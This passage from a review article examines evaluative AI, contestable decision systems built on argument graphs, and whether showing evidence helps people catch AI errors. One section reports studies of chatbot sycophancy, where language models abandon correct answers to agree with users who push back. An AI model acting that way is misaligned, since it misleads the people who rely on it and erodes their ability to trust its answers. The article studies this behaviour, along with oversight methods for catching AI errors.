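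Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. A house that the model misclassifies as medium-priced may look medium-priced to people too, so they could agree with the prediction without relying on it. Le and colleagues didn't test a group without AI support, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 53.3% came from people making the same mistake independently.

### When recommendations would do better

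Le and colleagues chose the 12 houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, a higher error rate than a tool worth using would usually have. The even split let them measure over-reliance and under-reliance equally well, but it favours any design that leads people to disagree with the AI more often.

Le and colleagues don't estimate what would happen with a more accurate model, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If *r* is the share of predictions that are correct, and the reliance rates stay the same, the share of cases with either kind of reliance error is

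Recommendations: 0.178*r* + 0.739(1 − *r*)

Evaluative AI: 0.244*r* + 0.533(1 − *r*)

At the experiment's 50% model accuracy, recommendations produce errors in 46% of cases and evaluative AI in 39%. Recommendations do better when the model is right 90% of the time, producing errors in 23% of cases compared with 27% for evaluative AI. The error rates are equal when the model is right about 76% of the time.

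Even this comparison is biased toward evaluative AI, because a person who rejects a wrong price still has two others to choose from. If people then found the correct price only half the time, recommendations would lead to more correct answers than evaluative AI once the model's accuracy passed about 61%.

The reliance rates would probably change, since people who noticed that a model was usually right might follow it more, with or without an explicit recommendation. Still, the calculation shows that the experiment can't support a general preference for evaluative AI. Someone choosing between the designs would need to know how accurate the model is on the cases its users will see, and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. Avoiding one missed melanoma might justify many unnecessary biopsies, which would move the break-even point well above 76%.

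### A second experiment with a different result

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. 375 people in Germany were given 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. Participants received a bonus of up to £6, depending on how accurate their estimates were.

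Kornowicz calculated the evidence with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. Positive contributions appeared as evidence for a high income and negative ones as evidence against it, in bar charts and in text written by a language model. There were five groups:

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 0.200 | 41.3 |
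| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evaluative AI, with evidence on request | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.154), which doesn't show that the designs work equally well. The gap between the best and worst groups is nearly half a standard deviation, which would matter if it were real, but the largest of ten gaps between pairs of groups tends to look big by chance. The evaluative group also took significantly longer than people who had no AI or only a recommendation.

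People in the evaluative group had to click one button to see evidence for a high income and another to see evidence against it. Of the 91 participants, 57 (62.6%) opened both in every round. This may not be unusual, since about two-thirds of participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, opened all the available documents.

Kornowicz also asked people how they had made their estimates. Of those without AI support, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55% in the evaluative group. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI support may have left some of the thinking to the AI. If so, showing them evidence for and against didn't prevent it. But people with AI support could also write about the AI, so mentioning fewer facts doesn't prove that they considered fewer.

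### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in many ways, and several of them could explain the conflicting results.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the house price low, medium or high? | Is the income above the median? |
| Features per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Share of correct predictions | 50% | 75% |
| Form of the recommendation | A price range | A probability |
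| Evidence visible at the start | Evidence on a low price | None |

The most important difference between the experiments may be the model's accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the calculation above gives reliance errors in about 32% of cases for both recommendations and evaluative AI. Le and colleagues' results therefore suggest that, with a model like Kornowicz's, there would be almost no difference between the two approaches. The tasks are too dissimilar for this to be a precise prediction, but it means the experiments conflict less than they seem to.

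The number of options also matters. When there were three prices, people could compare the evidence on each. Kornowicz's experiment had only two possible answers, so any evidence for a high income was also evidence against a low one. The evaluative group therefore received the same information as an ordinary explanation provides, but with two buttons added and no recommendation.

Kornowicz's recommendations also came in a particularly useful form, because participants had to estimate a probability and the AI suggested one. Anyone who copied it every time could expect to score about 0.178, close to the recommendation-only group's 0.173. The evaluative group had to work out a percentage themselves from as many as 20 bars and their descriptions. In the house-price experiment, the recommendation was only a price range, and participants still had to decide how confident to be.

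Hiding the evidence behind buttons probably doesn't explain everything. People who never clicked were in the same position as those without AI support, who scored 0.200, so a lack of clicks alone shouldn't have raised the average to 0.230. The choice of comparison group doesn't explain the conflict either. Both experiments included a group that saw a recommendation together with its evidence, and evaluative AI did better than that group in the first experiment but had a worse average score in the second.

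### Later trials and expert users

In Benk and Miller's experiment, which found no difference in accuracy, letting people explore alternative interpretations of the evidence didn't undo a recommendation's effect on their standard of evidence. Compared with people working alone, those who could explore and also saw a recommendation lowered their standard by 0.21, about as much as the 0.19 for those who saw only a recommendation.

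The effect of leaving out the recommendation is less certain. People who got evidence without a recommendation still lowered their standard by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The difference of 0.10 between them and the recommendation-only group is less than twice the standard error of either estimate, so it could be partly due to chance. People who knew more about the task were better at judging whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on their standard of evidence. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this bias as novices. However, all their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about a dermatologist examining a lesion.

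*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of experts. Thirty-five doctors and other medical providers watched simulated cases of injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had 30 seconds after hearing each case to finish deciding. In some cases they had no AI support. In others they saw a display of the important facts about the patient, either alone or followed by recommendations, 75% of which were correct.

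With the facts alone, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times those without AI support, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so it is unclear whether the facts helped. With both facts and recommendations, the odds were 1.80 times those without AI support, a statistically significant improvement. Adding recommendations was not significantly better than giving the facts alone.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations. Even before they appeared, the answers participants settled on were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in the cases with only the facts, although the displays were identical up to that point. Some of this gap could be due to chance or to which answers people later changed. Participants also switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of the 203 decisions where a correct recommendation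 appeared in time for them to use it.

This experiment tested only part of Miller's proposal, because the display collected facts without sorting them into evidence for and against each treatment. The participants also had little time to explore, and Miller would exclude such settings. Still, the experiment suggests that withholding recommendations can have a downside when experts are in a hurry.

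A language model's written account of the evidence can be easier to read than a bar chart, but it may not improve decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend, with an AI's recommendations available. Adding a language model's analyses didn't significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether the analyses appeared all at once or one after another. Everyone still saw a recommendation, so the study tested a richer explanation rather than evaluative AI as Miller describes it.

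The study closest to Miller's intended setting comes from a Norwegian hospital. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers had struggled to explain how the model worked, but the clinicians didn't need such an explanation. They trusted the system once a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. This supports Miller's view of what experts want from an AI, but it is evidence about trust, from three clinicians and nine infants. The team could show clinicians a prediction only after they had decided on further treatment, so the study couldn't measure whether it would have improved their decisions.

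## What does a user need in order to contest an output?

Checking an output means finding out whether it is correct, and contesting it means trying to get it changed. A doctor who spots a mistake in an AI's diagnosis can ignore the diagnosis, because the decision is hers. But if a bank's AI refuses someone a loan, finding a mistake in the refusal doesn't get them the loan.

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know the grounds for it and have a way to challenge them. The bank needs a rule for deciding whether the challenge is right, and it has to be able to change its decision. A doctor may want all of this too, if the tool would otherwise make the same mistake with her next patient.

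People can also contest an output without checking it, simply because they dislike it. A system for handling challenges can therefore go wrong by rejecting justified challenges or by accepting unjustified ones.

### From human review to argument

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines contestable systems as those that stay open to human intervention throughout their life, including while developers are still designing them. Its framework draws on earlier research, published from 2016 to 2021. In 2017, Hirsch and colleagues wrote about people challenging machine predictions. In 2019, Almada argued for "contestability by design", because developers make important choices about data and models before a system decides anything.

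The framework lists five features of a contestable system: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools for outsiders to examine the system. One possible safeguard is to run each decision through a second AI system outside the organisation and have a person review any disagreement.

Alfrink and colleagues also discuss Sarra, who argued in 2020 that people need arguments, not just opinions, to contest a decision. They therefore need an explanation of how the system reached the decision and why it was justified. They also need someone to answer them, so a human reviewer isn't enough if the person affected can't put their case to the reviewer.

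*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that lends only to people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant could dispute her refusal with evidence that her employer encouraged the break for training. She could also dispute the reasoning, because the rule penalises people who take parental leave. A regulator could dispute the whole model as biased. An explanation that only named "career breaks" as the most influential feature would help the applicant with the first challenge, but it wouldn't reveal the rule she would need to dispute in the second.

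Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that support or attack each other, and calculates which conclusions to accept. Leofante and colleagues favour it because researchers have already used it for explanations, for dialogue and for revising a system's knowledge. Their title, "Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation", is stronger than their case, because nobody has yet combined the parts into a complete system, and they also say that other formal methods could support some aspects of contestability. Weight of evidence, for example, already lets a doctor cancel a misleading feature and see the new total. The main advantage of argumentation is that she can also attack a reason with another reason, and the system can calculate the effect.

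### How an argument graph produces a verdict

The usual structure is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, a graph in which points are arguments and links show support or attack. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before any other argument is taken into account. A scoring rule then starts with the outermost arguments and works inwards to the claim.

One common rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the supporters of an argument into a single number. If their strengths are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined support is

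*s* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *v*ₙ)

The combined attack, *a*, comes from the same formula applied to the attackers. A lone supporter or attacker just keeps its own strength. If the argument's base score is *b*, its final score is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) when support is at least as strong as attack

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) when attack is stronger

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporting argument with a strength of 0.8 and one attacking argument with a strength of 0.4. The support is stronger by 0.4, so the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a system that accepts claims above 0.5 labels it true. A user then shows that the supporting argument deserves a strength of only 0.3. The attack is now stronger by 0.1, so the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the system labels the claim false.

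The user could get the same result by adding a counterargument. If it attacks the supporter with a strength of 0.625, the supporter's score falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.3. Adding one also leaves a reason in the graph for the next person to examine.

A challenge is less likely to succeed if the claim starts with a high base score. At 0.9, the same correction only lowers the final score from 0.94 to 0.81. Even removing the supporting argument would leave 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, so a user could refute the only argument for the claim without changing the verdict. To change it, they would have to strengthen the attack or dispute the base score, which has no supporting argument for them to examine.

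### Argumentative language models

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a language model to build these graphs. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then rates each from 0% to 100% in response to a separate prompt. It can do the same for each of those arguments, which produces a graph of seven arguments, counting the claim. DF-QuAD then calculates the verdict.

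The graph faithfully explains the last step, because the verdict follows entirely from the arguments and scores it shows. It doesn't explain why the language model gave an argument 90% rather than 50%, so a user can dispute that score but can't see where it came from.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. These are some of the accuracies for graphs with one layer of arguments:

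| Model and claims | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model sets the claim's base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

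In these tests, the graphs came close to the other methods only when the model also set the claim's base score. Starting from 0.5 reduced accuracy by 7 to 9 points, but it makes a claim easier to contest, because the verdict then depends only on whether the arguments for the claim are stronger than those against it.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that adding or strengthening an argument for the claim can never lower the claim's score, and adding or strengthening an argument against it can never raise the score. But a correct challenge may be too small to change the verdict, and under DF-QuAD it may have no effect. For instance, if one supporting argument has a strength of 1, weakening the others makes no difference.

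In one example, Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false. The argument against the claim had a score of 0.9 but contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 reversed the verdict.

### Changing the rule for future cases

That correction is an example of local contestability because it fixed only one verdict, and the model could repeat the fallacy on the next claim. With global contestability, a correction in one case can also improve the system's decisions in others.

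*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to let users contest its outputs. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions, and writes general arguments for and against each one, with conditions for when they apply. For a particular case, the model extracts the relevant facts, and the system removes any argument whose conditions aren't met. It then scores each decision from the remaining arguments using DF-QuAD, a method for calculating argument strength. The general arguments are shared between cases, so editing one affects every case that meets its conditions.

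ArgEval was tested on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines and 360 invented patients. One argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient's ability to manage daily life is below 50 on a 100-point scale. Rules written with an oncologist's help determined whether each treatment was "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended".

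The best of 16 versions matched 88.2% of these labels and the worst matched 44.3%. Asking the same two language models directly matched 87.8% and 86.3% of them. ArgEval also needed less computation, because it reused its general arguments instead of generating new ones for every patient.

The measure is lenient, though. A score from 0.5 to 1 counts as "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 as "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 as "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a system could match every label by giving every treatment exactly 0.5. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well the scores ranked the treatments, and such a system would do badly on that test.

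To test contestability, the researchers started with a version of the system that matched 80.1% of the labels and examined one patient for whom it had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too highly. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so that the system would treat a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as a reason against surgery. After these changes, the system matched 87.8% of the 3,240 labels across all patients, about 250 more than before. Its ranking score also rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

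This shows that a small correction to one case can improve the results for others. But the researchers chose the corrections themselves, knew the right labels, and measured the improvement on a set that included the patient they had corrected. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so the correction about that location could help in many cases. The experiment doesn't show how often a doctor would find the right argument to edit, or whether the edit would help with real patients.

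### Argument graphs for evaluative AI

In August 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed basing evaluative AI on argument graphs. Weight of evidence connects each fact directly to a hypothesis, but their graphs can have more layers. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. A doctor could accept that a patient has pneumonia and still challenge the link between pneumonia and a particular drug.

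The system then ranks the options by their final scores. In an example with illustrative numbers, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. Yin and colleagues stress that the ranking isn't a final decision, but a busy doctor could still just pick the first treatment on the list. Miller wanted evaluative AI to discourage that kind of shortcut.

Yin and colleagues set out seven principles for such rankings. For example, adding evidence for an option should never lower its rank, and two options with the same evidence should rank equally. Two other principles can conflict. Robustness requires that small changes to the evidence don't cause large reversals, while contestability requires that users can change the ranking. In the earlier example, lowering the supporter from 0.41 to 0.39 would reverse the verdict. That helps a user with a small but valid correction,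 but it is a problem if the 0.41 was only a rough guess. Yin and colleagues say it's unclear whether existing scoring rules produce robust rankings.

None of these argumentation papers reports an experiment in which users contested an output. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations, and Dejl and colleagues suggested user studies as future work. Leofante and colleagues cite evidence that being able to contest decisions affects how fair people think an AI is, but that doesn't show contesting makes decisions more accurate. In the wider field, too, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) noted in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that little of the knowledge about contestable AI by design had been evaluated with practitioners.

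Such experiments would need to test whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in a graph, whether they then make fewer errors, and whether this takes them longer than working alone, as Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues ask in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026). There is some reason to doubt that graphs help, since Lim, Shin and Hong found that people caught errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning than in the more structured formats they preferred.

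### When the user is wrong

A scoring rule calculates the effect of a user's correction, but it can't be used to check whether the correction is right. In the worked example, someone had to decide that the supporting argument should score 0.3 rather than 0.8. If users can set any score, an unjustified challenge is as likely to succeed as a justified one.

Users can also change the verdict without changing a score. After the correction, someone could restate the 0.3 argument in different words and add it as a second supporter. DF-QuAD would treat the two as separate, combine them into a support of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and raise the claim's score from 0.45 to about 0.56. That would return the verdict to "true", although nobody had given a new reason. Even ten supporters of strength 0.1 combine into a support of 0.65.

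Yin and colleagues recognise that users may supply misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose. They suggest limiting who can contribute and giving more weight to trusted contributors. These measures would help against spam, but a trusted doctor can still be wrong. The risk is greater with global contestability, because a bad correction spreads to other patients just as a good one does. It would be safer to apply an edit to one case at first and have someone else test it on past cases before it changes the general rule.

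Tools that help users contest an output can also help them reach a wrong answer. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that takes the score a user wants and finds which links in a graph to strengthen or weaken to produce it. The algorithm worked on artificial graphs. Starting from the user's preferred score makes sense for film recommendations, where the aim is to match the user's taste, but for a factual claim it would show users how to get the verdict they had already chosen, even if it is wrong.

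### When a chatbot gives in

The most common way to challenge an AI is to tell a chatbot that it's wrong. The chatbot can change its answer, but often for no good reason. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that pushback was more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one in both models it tested. When challenged, a Qwen model replaced 41.8% of its correct answers with wrong ones and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong answers. The rates for a Llama model were 43.1% and 14.0%.

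Pushing back can leave even users who are good at spotting errors with fewer correct answers. The user in the first section rejects 20 of an AI's 100 answers, of which 8 are correct and 12 are wrong. If they push back on those 20 and accept whatever the AI answers next, only about 6 will be correct at the Qwen model's rates. Accepting the original answers would have given them 8 correct answers, and working out the 20 cases themselves gave them 12.

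Models vary a lot, however. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often pushback without an argument changed models' answers to screened multiple-choice questions. The rate was 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. These are all small models, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest chatbots.

A model that never changes its answer can't be contested, so a low rate of changing answers isn't necessarily good. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 challenges to eleven frontier models and found that a single rate doesn't show whether a model is correcting errors or giving in. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The wording of the challenge also mattered, since the models that held up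 best when a user asserted the opposite answer weren't generally the ones that held up best when a user merely questioned the model's answer.

Giving a model room to reason may help it judge a challenge on its merits. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the balance between sycophancy and self-correction depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers again. Its results suggest that even a challenge with no content can prompt useful self-correction if the model has room to reason.

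One advantage of an argument graph is that a user must contest an output by changing a particular argument or score, so others can see what changed. A person or another system would still need to judge whether the change was justified. A chatbot could help by drafting counterarguments to the user's edit, but its tendency to give in to users would again be a problem.

### Legal rights in the European Union

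Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person has the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. These rights would apply to many automatic loan refusals, but generally not to a doctor's decision that takes an AI's advice into account, because a person made that decision.

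Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of those mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation uses a listed high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the organisation must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't give them a right to have it changed, so they may learn the reasons for the decision without gaining a way to challenge it.

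When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so the delay may also limit its use until those dates.

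## Does showing evidence help people catch errors?

People have to suspect that something is wrong with an AI's answer before they can contest it. Whether they suspect a problem depends partly on what the interface shows them with the answer.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and it wrongly answers "yes". If the interface shows only the answer, the user has to rely on what they already know. An accurate confidence score can raise their error discrimination *D*, but it doesn't help them choose between two answers with the same score.

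An explanation might include the populations of Brazil (about 213 million) and South America (about 430 million). A user who divides the first by the second gets just under 50% and sees that the answer is wrong, but one who doesn't may find the figures reassuring. A link to a population table would let the user check the figures too, if they open it and find the right line. The system could instead retrieve the passage with that line and display it, although it may pick the wrong passage. The interface could also show the two populations before the chatbot's "yes", so that the user can form a view without its influence.

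### Links to sources

The question about Brazil comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions each. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers had an explanation, some had links to three web pages, and some had both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

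| What Theta gave | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *D* | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 | 51.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. *D* is negative in the first row because the questions were misleading, and participants found Theta's wrong answers more plausible than its correct ones. Sources were the only addition that made participants accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But they raised *D* only to just above zero, and participants still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

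Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. Opening a source may not account for the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to do so. Most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, although Kim and colleagues had found that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

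Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" and then the two population figures that disproved it. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions seem to help people catch errors, but with only three examples, the questions themselves could explain some of the difference.

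### Passages compared with explanations

A link leaves the user to find the relevant part of a page. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* tested showing people the text directly. Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive. One group saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and another saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same paragraphs. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

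| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.10 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.30 |

Here *D* is calculated from how often people agreed with the model's verdict, whether or not they had seen it. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

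When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Si and colleagues describe the model in these cases as "convincingly wrong". Participants often said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was mistaken. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a problem and looked harder. But explanations saved time. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages, with almost the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%).

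Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but made them less accurate when the model had been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time for wins. The model's argument against the claim correctly put him fifth, but its argument for the claim contained made-up evidence that he was third. Someone who didn't know the answer had no way to tell which argument was false.

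Even with the passages, people were only 54% accurate when the model was wrong, which is close to guessing. One reason may be that they and the model relied on the same ten paragraphs, which contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some of that evidence was missing, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people with the passages did worse too. It is hard for users to catch a system's mistakes when it shows them the same incomplete evidence it used for its answer.

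In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar choice with a newer model. Their 162 participants checked 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. One answer might be that a study of capercaillie, a large grouse, took place in Scotland. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes. Participants checked the answers using the full article, three paragraphs that a keyword search had picked out, or a language model's explanation.

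| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% | 0.65 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% | 0.65 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% | 0.39 |

The last two columns are estimates from the other figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but people who saw an explanation missed far more of the AI's mistakes. They also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article and 4.3 for those with the paragraphs.

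Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate, because 70% of the answers were correct. By that standard, people with the three paragraphs relied on the AI too little. But they had the same *D* as people with the full article. The paragraphs may work less well for complicated answers. For lists and summaries, accuracy was lower with the paragraphs than with the full article, although the difference wasn't quite significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

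The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. Even so, its output sometimes indicated that the answer was wrong. A prompt to look for mistakes might have exposed more of them.

Explanations can still lead to more correct decisions if the AI is usually right. Assuming that people's acceptance rates stay the same, explanations do better than sources or passages when the AI's accuracy is above about 75% in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 70% in Si and colleagues' and 74% in Irons and colleagues'. These figures treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. If the AI is right 95% of the time, passages would be better, based on Irons and colleagues' results, only if the first mistake did more than about 6.6 times as much harm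 as the second.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of assistance make people better at checking a chatbot's facts. They tested more kinds than any of these studies. Their work was on amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, even ones that are better than them at the task.

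Their participants judged whether individual sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers were accurate. A typical sentence, about phosphorus and nitrogen in lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Trained fact-checkers had decided the correct label for each of the 1,918 sentences. Participants could search the web, so even those without AI assistance could look for evidence.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts in five steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the assistant couldn't invent quotations, though it could still choose irrelevant or misleading ones.

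The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the assistant's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. They then compared ten groups of about 72 people on the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or less. The assistant judged only 60.5% of these sentences correctly.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
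|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |
| Combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence (six groups) | No significant improvement |

Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of assistance that significantly improved accuracy. Participants who received them never saw the assistant's verdict. When that verdict was right, the search results raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. *D* therefore rose from about 0.33 to 0.43.

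People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the assistant was wrong, worse than people did without any help. This happened even though the interface warned participants in several places that the assistant could be misleading.

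The quotations probably helped because finding evidence and judging it are separate tasks. The assistant could find a useful web page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and people who saw only the page could reach their own conclusions. The search results alone didn't have the same benefit, perhaps because people had more text to read and nothing indicated which parts mattered.

This result calls for caution. The improvement had a *p*-value of .023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the same baseline, and a strict correction for that would require a value below about .006. The quotations significantly outperformed the opposing arguments and a verdict with a confidence score, but not the other six kinds of assistance. In a separate test, where accurate participants could earn a bonus, people with quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, which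 wasn't a significant difference.

The study also wasn't a fair test of confidence scores. The assistant's confidence could range from 50% to 100%, but all 280 sentences had scores between 50% and 62%, so the scores could do little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues chose those 280 sentences because they wanted people to check only the cases where the AI was unsure. The AI judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, while the most common answer among several people was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, people did better than the AI, judging 71.3% correctly.

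Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and people's verdicts when it wasn't gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% with a later group of people who had the search results and quotations. The combination achieved complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than either the AI or people alone.

It isn't clear how much of the two-point increase came from the evidence. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, while the 91.3% came from a group that was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, and practice made a big difference. In another round, with more experienced participants, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the quotations. Showing these participants everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, significantly reduced their accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

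The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the results on, so it might not work as well on new sentences.

Routing also limits which errors people can catch. The figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, none of which people checked. These errors make up about three-quarters of the mistakes that remained at 91.3% accuracy. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. Improving on that would require the AI to be more accurate or better at recognising when it might be wrong, or people to check some of its confident verdicts.

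### Content and order

None of these experiments isolates the effect of order, so they can't show whether people should see the evidence before the AI's verdict. In Jain and colleagues' study, the people who did best never saw the assistant's verdict. In Irons and colleagues' study, everyone saw the AI's answer before they opened the article, paragraphs or explanation. The paragraphs still worked well, so evidence doesn't have to come first to be useful.

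The experiments do show the effect of adding the AI's explanation to the same kind of evidence. The table gives the results without and then with the explanation, including the sensitivity measure *d′* from the first section, calculated here from group averages.

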